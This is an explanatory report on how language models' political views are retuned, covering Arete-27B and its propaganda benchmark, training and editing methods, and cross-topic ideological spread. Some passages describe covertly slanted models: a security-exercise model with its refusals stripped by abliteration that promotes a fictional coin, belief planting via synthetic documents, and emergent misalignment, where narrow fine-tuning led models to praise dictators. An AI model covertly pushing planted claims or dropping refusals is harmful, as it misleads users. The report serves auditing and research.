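The best-documented correction is Arete-27B, which the American company Nous Research released on 6 November 2026. In *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), the company says it started from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B because this was the most capable model that people could run locally and because it often refused, deflected or gave the party's framing on political subjects. Nous Research also worries that agents built on the leading AI labs' models could all make the same mistakes at once, because it thinks those labs share a very similar worldview. Open weights let other people produce models with different values.

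Nous trained Qwen to imitate the answers of a teacher model, Inkling, which is an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, Nous wanted an open teacher because the terms of closed models restrict training on their output. Nous collected 34,878 prompts on seven topics, had both Inkling and Qwen answer them, and accepted 29,236 of Inkling's answers for training.

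Those answers came to about 26.4 million tokens, or roughly 900 per example. Nous trained on them twice, for a total of about 52.8 million tokens. It adjusted all the language weights instead of using LoRA, and used no reinforcement learning. The dataset is at least 27 times the size of the one WokeAI used for Tankie, but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a typical pretraining run.

General ability barely changed. On Nous's own test of agent tasks, the score went from 65.77 to 65.60 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it rose from 67 to 70 per cent, though Nous does not claim that the retuning caused the improvement.

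### What the test measures

Nous built its test, Propaganda_Eval, before it began training. The test has 803 prompts about subjects that the Chinese government censors or has an official account of, and each prompt comes with two to four required facts from a source document. Of these prompts, 564 ask about a documented fact, 222 test whether the model accepts an official interpretation, and 17 are worded to block an evasive answer (Park, 2026, *Arete-27B*).

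Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, gives each answer two scores. The fact score runs from 0 to 5. An answer gets 5 if it states every required fact, and 0 if it states none or contradicts any. The propaganda score records whether the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own, and Grok must quote the phrase that does so. Describing the official line as the party's view doesn't count.

| Model | Average fact score (0–5) | Answers with any propaganda |
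|---|---|---|
| Inkling (teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (starting model) | 2.32 | 22% |

Retuning cut the number of answers that adopted the official line from about 177 of the 803 to about 7, but raised the fact score by only 0.66 points. Among the other models, too, adopting the line less often does not always go with a higher fact score. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, states slightly more of the facts than Arete but adopts the official line far more often. Google's Gemma almost never adopts it but states fewer of the facts, either because it lacks them or because it leaves them out.

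Arete still scored zero on 216 answers, down from Qwen's 359. Only about 7 of Arete's answers adopted the official line, so at least 209 of its zeros must have another cause. In those cases, the model left out every required fact, got one wrong for some other reason, or gave no answer. Likewise, at least 182 of Qwen's zeros were unrelated to the official line. The training may therefore have replaced the propaganda without making ordinary ignorance or vagueness less common.

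The training method makes this plausible, because a model can learn from thousands of examples to stop presenting the party's account as its own, and apply that habit to new questions, but it can't work out the details of an unfamiliar statute that way. Nous had removed every training prompt that overlapped the test, so Arete had to rely mostly on facts Qwen had already learned. The largest gains came where the official line had been most common. On freedom of expression, propaganda fell from 60 to 1 per cent and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44.

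### Can Nous grade its own work?

Nous wrote the test and chose the judge, the teacher and the source documents. It also drew the training and test prompts from the same seven topics, so a high score could partly reflect the model learning what this test rewards.

Nous didn't tell Grok which model had written an answer, and the judge and the teacher come from different companies. Staff graded 25 prompts by hand and revised Grok's instructions three times where its grades differed from theirs. Nous also published the prompts, facts, grading scripts and training data, so anyone can rerun everything with another judge. These precautions make it unlikely that the fall from 22 per cent is an artefact, especially as Grok had to quote evidence for each finding. They are less reassuring about the fact score, which depends on what Nous decided an answer must contain. The 25 prompts are also only 3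 per cent of the test, and because Nous adjusted the instructions to fit them, Grok's agreement with staff on those prompts can't show how well it grades the rest.

Relying on a single judge is also a risk. In the CTGT study, four judges scored DeepSeek's answer on the Great Leap Forward at 35, 30, 40 and 8 out of 100, though all four scored it well below the answer on the Holodomor. A different judge might therefore produce a different propaganda rate for Arete but still show a sharp fall.

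A more serious gap is that Arete's results can't be assumed to hold in Chinese, because the training and test prompts, as Park notes, are all in English. Waight and colleagues found that state media had the strongest effect in Chinese, and China Media Project reports that when Rager and Bau got a DeepSeek model to list its forbidden topics, it gave a completely different list in Chinese.

### Is the state line shallow?

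Retuning on 52.8 million tokens can nearly eliminate the official line, but that doesn't prove the line was only a superficial addition to a model that already contained accurate information. Nous says it has "addressed a potential root cause" of Qwen's behaviour, including a reported tendency of Chinese models to write less secure code for American clients. Propaganda_Eval doesn't test code, so it can't support that part of the claim.

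Some evidence does suggest that the government's line is a thin layer. In Bladon and Bent's measurements, Qwen 2.5 showed no preference for China until chat training. CTGT also found that the line doesn't automatically come with other skills. When it trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American model, on DeepSeek's answers to finance problems, the model became no more protective of China. But Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the study doesn't establish why. The finance answers may have contained too little about Chinese politics to teach the line.

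A little training can change a model's political answers whichever way they leaned before, so the ease of removing a government's line is weaker evidence than it seems that the line was shallow. It took only 6,400 articles to push Llama towards Beijing's positions, and under a million tokens to make Tankie give Marxist-Leninist answers. If any view that a little training can change is shallow, then Llama's earlier views were shallow too, and so are Arete's new ones.

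A better test would compare Arete with a pretrained-only Qwen, in Chinese as well as English. If the pretrained-only model already gave the official line in Chinese, Nous would have covered over something learned from the pretraining data. If it didn't, Nous would have removed something Alibaba added later. The answer could also differ by topic. The section "How firmly does the model hold its new beliefs?" covers whether the old answers return after further training.

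### Is the correction itself ideological?

One answer is that restoring facts is not ideological. Training a model to acknowledge a documented event that it denies makes it more accurate, and anyone can check the source. Most of Nous's prompts are requests for such facts. The scoring also allows a model to explain the party's position if it attributes that position to the party.

The opposing answer starts with Nous's own title, in which the company says it trained the model "To Reinforce Western Values". Nous says that labs should make models that fit their own values and worldviews, and doesn't claim neutrality. It also thanks Alibaba for the raw material. The seven topics include the state versus the free market, on which people disagree without denying any facts. Calling something "propaganda" also means taking a position, and Waight and colleagues avoided the word because people can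 use it as a political cudgel.

The scoring rules cover both factual accuracy and opinion. An answer that replaces a fact with the official account gets a propaganda score of 2, which is mostly a judgement about accuracy. An answer that states the facts correctly but endorses the government's conduct gets a 1. If a model accurately described a Chinese data law and added that it was a reasonable way to protect citizens, Nous would count the answer as propaganda, although the added remark is an opinion. Training a model to stop denying what the law says is a factual correction, but training it to stop approving of the law is ideological retuning, even if most readers outside China would prefer the result. Arete's training appears to do both, and the published propaganda rate combines them.

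Matched questions about China and other countries would show how much of the change is specific to China. If Arete became equally unwilling to defend surveillance by Beijing and by Washington, it would have learned to be cautious about endorsing governments in general. If it criticised only Beijing, it would have switched from one government's side to another's. Propaganda_Eval can't distinguish these outcomes, because all its prompts are about China.

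## How is a worldview trained into a model?

Nous Research retuned Arete by training it to imitate another model's answers, which is one of several methods. Most of these methods repeatedly run the model, measure how far its output is from what the maker wants, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that gap. The measurement doesn't include whether the output is true. The methods differ mainly in what the maker supplies, which can be texts, pairs of answers or a scoring rule. Knowledge editing instead calculates a change to a few weights directly.

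### Imitating chosen text

In supervised fine-tuning, the maker supplies text and the training makes the model more likely to produce it. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss (the number that training reduces) is the average surprise at each next token:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a training text contains the words "taxation is theft", and the model gives "theft" a probability of 0.02 after "taxation is". That token contributes −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution falls to about 0.7.

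Each step raises the logit for "theft" in proportion to 1 − p, here 0.98, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If "necessary" had a probability of 0.2, its logit falls by one of the largest amounts, although the text never mentions it. Training therefore suppresses most the competing answers the model was most likely to give, and it changes the model most on text the model had given a low probability.

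The training text can be documents, as with Enoch and Yotsuba, or questions with answers, as with Satoshi 7B and Arete. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) tried both. This was the Brown University project whose leader spoke of retuning a model in a day on a laptop, though the paper reports using one data-centre graphics card. The team collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with American conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning sections of Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B, a larger model, to remove irrelevant or off-message posts and to write an instruction that each remaining post could answer. This gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples.

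The instruction data moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass, a two-axis political questionnaire, while training on unstructured text was an inefficient way to move them. Plain documents can still have a large effect, as the 6,400 scripted news articles did on Llama 2. The researchers gave that model chat training afterwards.

A model trained to imitate text also copies its style, which an auditor can look for. After training on social media posts, Llama answered a question about inflation with "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The left-trained Mistral ended a statement of its ideology with the stray words "can't afford it". The same model called itself a libertarian, so a model's description of its own politics may not match what its maker intended.

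A shift on a political test is weaker evidence of political training than it looks. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on eight datasets, one political and one control for each of four ordinary tasks, such as summarisation. Across 2,693 test results, fine-tuning significantly affected the scores, even with methods that change few weights, and so did the wording of the prompt. An auditor therefore needs a model fine-tuned on control data to tell how much of a shift comes from slanted data.

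### Preferring one answer to another

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference training does both. Its older form first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a maker can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair in their method, DPO, is:

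L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − ln(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] )

- x is the prompt, a the preferred answer and b the rejected one.
- π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of answer a.
- π₀ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting model.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

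Agiza and colleagues used this method too. They had Llama 3 70B write two opposing answers to each instruction, producing 2,800 pairs for the right-leaning model and 2,300 for the left-leaning one. One right-leaning pair was about the effect of President Biden's policies, with "devastating consequences" in the preferred answer and "positive consequences" in the rejected one.

The following numbers for that pair are invented. The starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, which makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times more likely. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Later, the preferred answer has risen to −55 and the rejected one has fallen to −58, which makes the preferred answer about 20 times more likely. The bracket is now 5 − (−8) = 13, which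 is the change in log-odds between the two answers. With β at 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(1.3) ≈ 0.24.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred answer had fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 15, the bracket would still be 13, even though both answers had become less likely. The lost probability would have gone to other answers, and the maker may not have read any of them.

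Training on a preference pair can also affect a model in ways the pair's maker didn't intend. Another PoliTune instruction was about how to make sure sources are credible. The preferred answer relied on outlets and think tanks that "share my values", including Fox News and the Heritage Foundation. The rejected answer named the *New York Times* and the BBC, but also recommended cross-checking several outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair therefore discourages cross-checking as well as the use of those two news outlets.

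The team had GPT-4 place answers on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the models' answers shifted in the direction of their training. But the evidence is narrow. The paper lists five scoring prompts, two of them identical, and all are direct questions about ideology, a party or a politician. The answers show that the models' stated opinions changed, but not whether their factual claims did. All four datasets were political, so there was no control fine-tune.

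Auditors can also use the term inside the DPO loss. Anyone who has both the original model (π₀) and the retuned one (π) can compute ln(π/π₀) for two opposed answers and see how far training favoured one over the other. This works whatever training method the maker used.

### Rewarding firmness

With the third approach, the maker doesn't have to supply the text that the model learns to write. The model writes several answers to each question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the aim was better mathematics. If the answers in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

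Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from a single answer, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

The communist model MLMLML was trained with ProleWiki material and a political reward. It started as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and its training data was about 4,500 questions and answers. On the model card, percyraskova writes that the training rewards "ideological firmness", coherence and accuracy, and penalises hedging, "bourgeois framing" and "both-sidesing", which means presenting two sides as equally credible.

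Suppose the model writes four answers to "What is imperialism?" A firm Marxist-Leninist answer scores 0.9, two partial ones score 0.5 each, and a survey of competing theories scores 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In basic GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes the survey's accurate sentences less likely along with its balanced framing.

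Only relative scores matter. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 would have produced the same four advantages, because the formula divides by the spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among the method's biases. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question except to stay near the reference. Reward training can therefore only build on answers the model already gives some of the time.

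The project's training repository, *prolewiki-llm*, describes more than 17 reward functions and lists six main layers of checks. One layer uses a separate language model to test whether the model's answer logically implies the reference answer. Others check whether the answer contradicts itself, addresses the question, uses terms in sensible grammatical roles and keeps its reasoning inside the expected markers. The last layer rewards analysis and penalises "buzzword salad". This penalty suggests that the developer expected the model to score well by stringing Marxist terms together.

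Most of these checks would work for any subject. The worldview enters mainly through the reference answers, which come from ProleWiki. The card defines accuracy as being "faithful to Marxist-Leninist theory and historical evidence", but none of the six layers compares an answer with an outside source, so the listed checks can only measure agreement with ProleWiki. In *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, the reward depended on whether a mathematical answer was correct.

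Penalising balance can be justified, because a model that gave equal time to both sides on whether the measles vaccine causes autism would mislead its users. But a rule that penalises hedging in general also penalises expressing uncertainty where the evidence is mixed. percyraskova says openly that the model is not meant to be neutral where Marxism-Leninism "has definite answers". The model card gives no test results, so it documents what the training rewarded but not how much the model changed.

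### Documents from an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses the same next-token loss as supervised fine-tuning, but on documents that the maker generates to support a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a "universe context" for each claim, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

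The context supplies background, supporting reasons and consequences, so the documents don't contradict each other. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a writer would need to know whether the Earth's year had changed length. A language model then writes news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world. The team produced 40,000 documents for each claim and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

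This material changes what the model does in chats, even though none of it needs to look like a chat. When a user asked for code to run a smart oven, the retuned model could use the false temperature without anyone mentioning it. The section "How firmly does the model hold its new beliefs?" covers how well such claims hold up when challenged.

SDF resembles what state media did to Chinese web text, in that a single source fills many apparently separate documents with the same account. A maker who uses it no longer needs a library of sympathetic writing, but the method is designed to teach particular claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, compares it with training on conversations in which a speaker states liberal or conservative views. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis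 changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour on other tasks. The views stated in conversations did carry over, though the effect was weaker on questions further from the training topics. Training a model on facts that support a political position may therefore not make it adopt that position.

### Changing one stored association

Knowledge editing treats a fact as a link from a subject through a relation to an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves such links. They scrambled the subject's name with random noise so that the model usually stopped giving the correct answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its original value and measured how much of the answer's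 probability came back. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Much of this recall passes through feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token's position separately. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk is the value, which carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the software searches for a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that k retrieves v. In a simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give, the change is:

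W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v. The added term is a rank-one matrix, one column multiplied by one row, like a LoRA product with an inner dimension of 1. The edit also changes the values of other subjects whose keys overlap with k. If another subject's key has the same length as k and an overlap of 0.3 with it, where 1 means identical, that subject's value shifts by 30 per cent of the change made to the edited subject's value. ROME's full formula includes a correction that reduces this interference, but damage still accumulates over repeated edits.

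AlphaEdit is an attempt to prevent it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P that removes any part of an edit those keys would pick up. If Δ is the proposed edit, then:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The method guarantees that the sampled facts keep their old values however large the edit is, but only approximately, because it allows changes in directions that those facts barely use. The guarantee doesn't cover other facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model's score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 64.4 per cent for ROME. This test is easy to pass, since a new answer with a probability of 0.002 passes if the old answer has 0.001.

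Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these main results but found that the advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families. Performance held for up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also damaged the model's general ability and its handling of requests it should refuse.

Even thousands of edits would not give a model a worldview. Each edit stores an answer about one subject, and Meng and colleagues note that it works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not mention it when asked about Parisian landmarks. A worldview also includes judgements that don't fit this format, such as how to weigh liberty against protection. Slocum and colleagues split each universe context into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit, but the edited models often picked up one aspect of the story without connecting it to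 the rest.

A single edit can still have wide effects. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased its bias in most other categories, including some unrelated to gender. This looks more like spillover than a connected set of beliefs. Even so, an auditor who finds one altered fact can't assume nothing else changed. None of the makers of the slanted models described above has reported using knowledge editing.

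### What each method leaves behind

The table compares the methods. The figures for data come from the cases above and from Youssef and colleagues, and are not minimum requirements.

| Method | Data | Scale of change | Typical result | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Hundreds to millions of texts or answers | All weights, or LoRA matrices about 1% as large | New opinions, claims and style | Habits of the training text, such as its tone |
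| DPO | Pairs of opposed answers (PoliTune: 2,300 to 2,800) | As above | One side's answers replace the other's | A large shift in the relative probability of opposed answers |
| GRPO | Questions and a scoring rule (MLMLML: about 4,500 questions) | As above | More of whatever the rule rewards | The rule's preferences, such as fewer hedges |
| SDF | Tens of thousands of documents per claim | As above | The model uses a chosen claim in related tasks | Consistent supporting detail for a claim that outside sources contradict |
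| ROME | One sentence | One matrix | A new answer about one subject | A rank-one change in one layer |
| AlphaEdit | One sentence per fact | A few matrices | Many separate new answers | Changes confined to a few layers |

ROME leaves the most distinctive trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of the edit can help identify the edited layer. The first four methods are much harder to tell apart by examining the weights, because LoRA, a way of storing a change, works with any of their losses. PoliTune's supervised and DPO versions and the SDF experiments all used LoRA, whereas Arete's supervised training changed all the language weights. Comparing weights can therefore show that someone fine-tuned a model, and roughly where, without showing what the training rewarded.

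Loss of ability isn't a reliable sign of retuning either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that models lose flexibility when developers fine-tune them on highly specialised tasks, but Arete's general scores barely changed.

### Methods in combination

A published model may have gone through several of these methods in turn. For example, the cyber lab of the American technology company World Wide Technology (WWT) built a deliberately compromised model for a security exercise. According to WWT Cyber Lab's *Ablated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct + LeagueCoin Propaganda*, the lab first removed the model's refusals by abliteration. It then used LoRA to train the model to promote LeagueCoin, a fictional cryptocurrency, within otherwise useful financial advice. In the exercise, the model acted as a financial assistant called NEURO, and participants had to find both changes before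 the organisers replaced it with a clean model.

The second stage used only 59 examples. The lab estimates that the model mentions LeagueCoin about 80 per cent of the time when someone asks about cryptocurrency or speculative investments, but its answers about retirement planning or Apple shares usually don't mention it. The lab doesn't say how it arrived at that figure. An auditor who asked only about pensions would probably notice neither the LeagueCoin promotion nor the loss of refusals, because the second shows up only when someone makes a harmful request.

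LeagueCoin is an easy case partly because the coin doesn't exist, so training didn't have to override anything the starting model had already learned about it. Fifty-nine examples might have much less effect if they taught a claim that contradicts thousands of pages of pretraining text. Learning to recommend a coin is also a smaller change than learning a political outlook. WWT Cyber Lab labels the model unsafe and says it is for research and teaching, including tests of commercial tools that scan models for tampering.

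AI companies also routinely combine methods. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trains its Claude models with synthetic documents about their intended values, supervised examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. Largely the same techniques can give a model a company's values or an activist's, so knowing that a maker used SDF or GRPO doesn't help identify its purpose.

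The order of the training stages can matter as much as the data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. An auditor with only the fine-tuning datasets could not tell the two models apart.

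## How far does narrow training spread to other subjects?

A model fine-tuned on answers about tax policy may also change its answers about prisons, medicine and music. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) call it ideological generalisation when training on one narrow subject shifts a model's ideology on subjects absent from the training data. They tested for it in GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune, training it on 50 to 200 questions and answers each time.

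Most of the data looks harmless. For the economics sets, a Claude model wrote three versions of answers to 200 technical questions. The right-leaning answers stressed efficiency and government failures, the left-leaning answers stressed inequality and market failures, and the third version was balanced. The instructions excluded parties, politicians and culture-war topics. Other sets covered taste in music, workplace policy, supplement marketing and food safety. One set, on food pseudoscience, was deliberately false. The researchers reviewed every answer, and every set passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

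### Breadth

A judge model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p in category k, the shift is:

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

Here s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers to the same question. Breadth is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. These are some of the shifts after economics training:

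| Category | Right-leaning answers | Balanced answers | Left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Hobbies and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Both slanted models and the balanced model moved in all ten ideological categories. The balanced model moved right by an average of 0.05, so about a quarter of the right-leaning model's average shift of −0.20 may come from training on economics itself rather than from the slant.

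More practical data had similar effects. Graham and colleagues trained models on 62 business questions, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, and got about three-quarters of the shift that the academic economics answers had produced. Training on fifty answers written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant moved the model left by 0.15, nearly as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

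The judge doesn't seem to have created these shifts, since judges from three other model families largely agreed on their direction. The researchers also ran a test that needs no judge, in which the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to 159 questions. The original model chose the left-coded answer 70 per cent of the time, the balanced economics model 59 per cent, the right-leaning one 42 per cent and the left-leaning one 86 per cent.

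### Amplification

Examples in a prompt can also slant a model without any training. To measure what fine-tuning adds, the researchers put five of the training questions and answers into the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. Amplification is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the prompted model's shift.

On new economics questions, right-leaning training moved the answers by −0.26, only slightly more than right-leaning examples did (−0.21). Outside economics, the gap between training and examples was much larger on the right than on the left. Averaged over the ten ideological categories, left-leaning training moved the model by +0.20 and left-leaning examples by +0.15. Right-leaning training moved it by −0.21, but right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01, and on criminal justice they moved it to the left.

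Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. Their figures support this for left-leaning economics, but a publisher who relied on the preview would have missed most of the rightward shift. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few examples can easily move it further left but not back.

### Extreme answers

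The researchers also tested the models with 85 leading prompts that invited hard-right views on subjects such as race science and antisemitism. On a scale from 0 (no extreme content) to 1, the original model scored 0.09, the right-leaning economics model 0.28, and a model trained to prefer country music 0.65.

The score of 0.28 is hard to interpret, because the balanced economics model also scored 0.28, as did a model trained to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop. The scoring rule may explain this, since an answer scores near 0 only if it argues against the prompt, and one that deflects or refuses without explanation scores about 0.5. A model that has learned to answer drily can therefore score higher without expressing any hateful view. In another run, with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, so the slant probably does raise the score.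 The country-music result is stronger, because that model scored more than twice as high as its left-coded counterpart.

Another test used 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes. A score of 1 means the model fully pushed back. The original model scored 0.74, the supplement-marketing model 0.59 and the food-pseudoscience model 0.10. The food-pseudoscience model was trained on false answers and also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so we can learn little from it about the effects of harmless data. The results for two other models are more worrying, because a fact-checker could have approved their training data. The one trained on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine scored 0.58, and the one trained on right-leaning business answers scored 0.51.

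### Does this happen in open-weight models?

Graham and colleagues repeated the work on the open-weight Gemma 3 12B, using LoRA. The average shifts were smaller, at +0.09 after training on left-leaning economics and −0.04 after right-leaning economics. They describe the shifts as consistent in direction with those in GPT-4.1, but balanced economics moved Gemma by −0.06. On this measure, the right-leaning data moved Gemma no further right than the balanced data did.

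On forced-choice questions, Gemma chose the left-coded answer 39 per cent of the time before training, 32 per cent after training on balanced economics and 21 per cent after training on right-leaning economics. But the order of the options can distort such a test. When the researchers reversed the order for GPT-4.1, the version trained on right-leaning economics changed its usual answer on 40 per cent of the questions. They don't report reversing it for Gemma. The evidence that a slant spreads in open-weight models is therefore stronger for left-leaning data than for right-leaning data.

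Adding ordinary material to the training data weakens the effect. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of everyday and coding questions, the left-leaning GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift and still leaned further left in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's average shift fell to −0.02, with significant changes in only two categories. (Mixing also affects model diffing, which "What can be learned by comparing the model with the one it was made from?" covers.)

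The effect doesn't depend on machine-written data. Training GPT-4.1 on questions and answers published by conservative and libertarian think tanks moved it by −0.07, and training it on those published by progressive ones moved it by +0.11, though this material was openly political. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models that don't reason before answering. The researchers also chose the test categories by hand, so they could have missed shifts on subjects they didn't test.

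### Learning what kind of speaker would say this

The leading explanation is that the model learns what kind of speaker would give the training answers. In pretraining, a model learns from many writers, and a writer's views on one subject tend to go with particular views on others. For example, someone who writes like a free-market economist is more likely to favour long prison sentences. If fine-tuning makes that kind of writer more likely in general, the model's answers about prisons will change too. Graham and colleagues think this explains part of what they saw, but they base this on reading the outputs and did not test it.

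At least one of their results suggests a simpler explanation. Models trained on right-leaning economics were slightly more likely to choose "right" at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, while those trained on left-leaning economics did the opposite. Economic views presumably don't affect how people stir, so this looks like an association between words.

Much of the evidence for the speaker explanation comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent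 on a broader set of 48. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, which implied a different kind of author, the effect largely disappeared.

Nadaf looked for this implied author inside Qwen2.5-14B. He had the model read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. He then removed those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code, the educational version produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure one, so the original contrast between the two may not hold for every model.

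The form of the training text also affects how far the training spreads. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models, and could cause misalignment by strengthening a single feature. But text on a relevant subject was not enough to cause misalignment, and the structure or machine-written phrasing of the answers was also important. A maker who trains on books and articles may therefore see less spread than one who trains on chat answers.

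False training data may be a separate cause. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent with mild errors to over 60 per cent with the worst. The researchers think the harm comes from training a model to assert what it still represents as false. The model believed false news claims more when they taught them through a coherent story than when they trained it simply to assert them, and it became less misaligned for 11 of the 12 claims. This mechanism could help explain the food-pseudoscience model, but not the models trained on defensible economics.

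A model can express new opinions without a change in how it represents truth internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character changed its behaviour but had little effect on this representation, whereas emergent misalignment changed it well beyond the harmful subject used in training. Graham and colleagues measured only their models' answers, so either pattern could apply.

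### General political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry a slant from one topic to another. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small open-weight models on each of six topics, such as crime and immigration, and compared the activations of individual neurons, the network's processing units. About 4.35 per cent of neurons, which they called general political neurons, differed strongly between the two versions on every topic. Another 0.65 per cent were specific to particular topics.

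Copying the activations of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original moved the original model's answers right on all six topics. Copying the activations of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected one topic.

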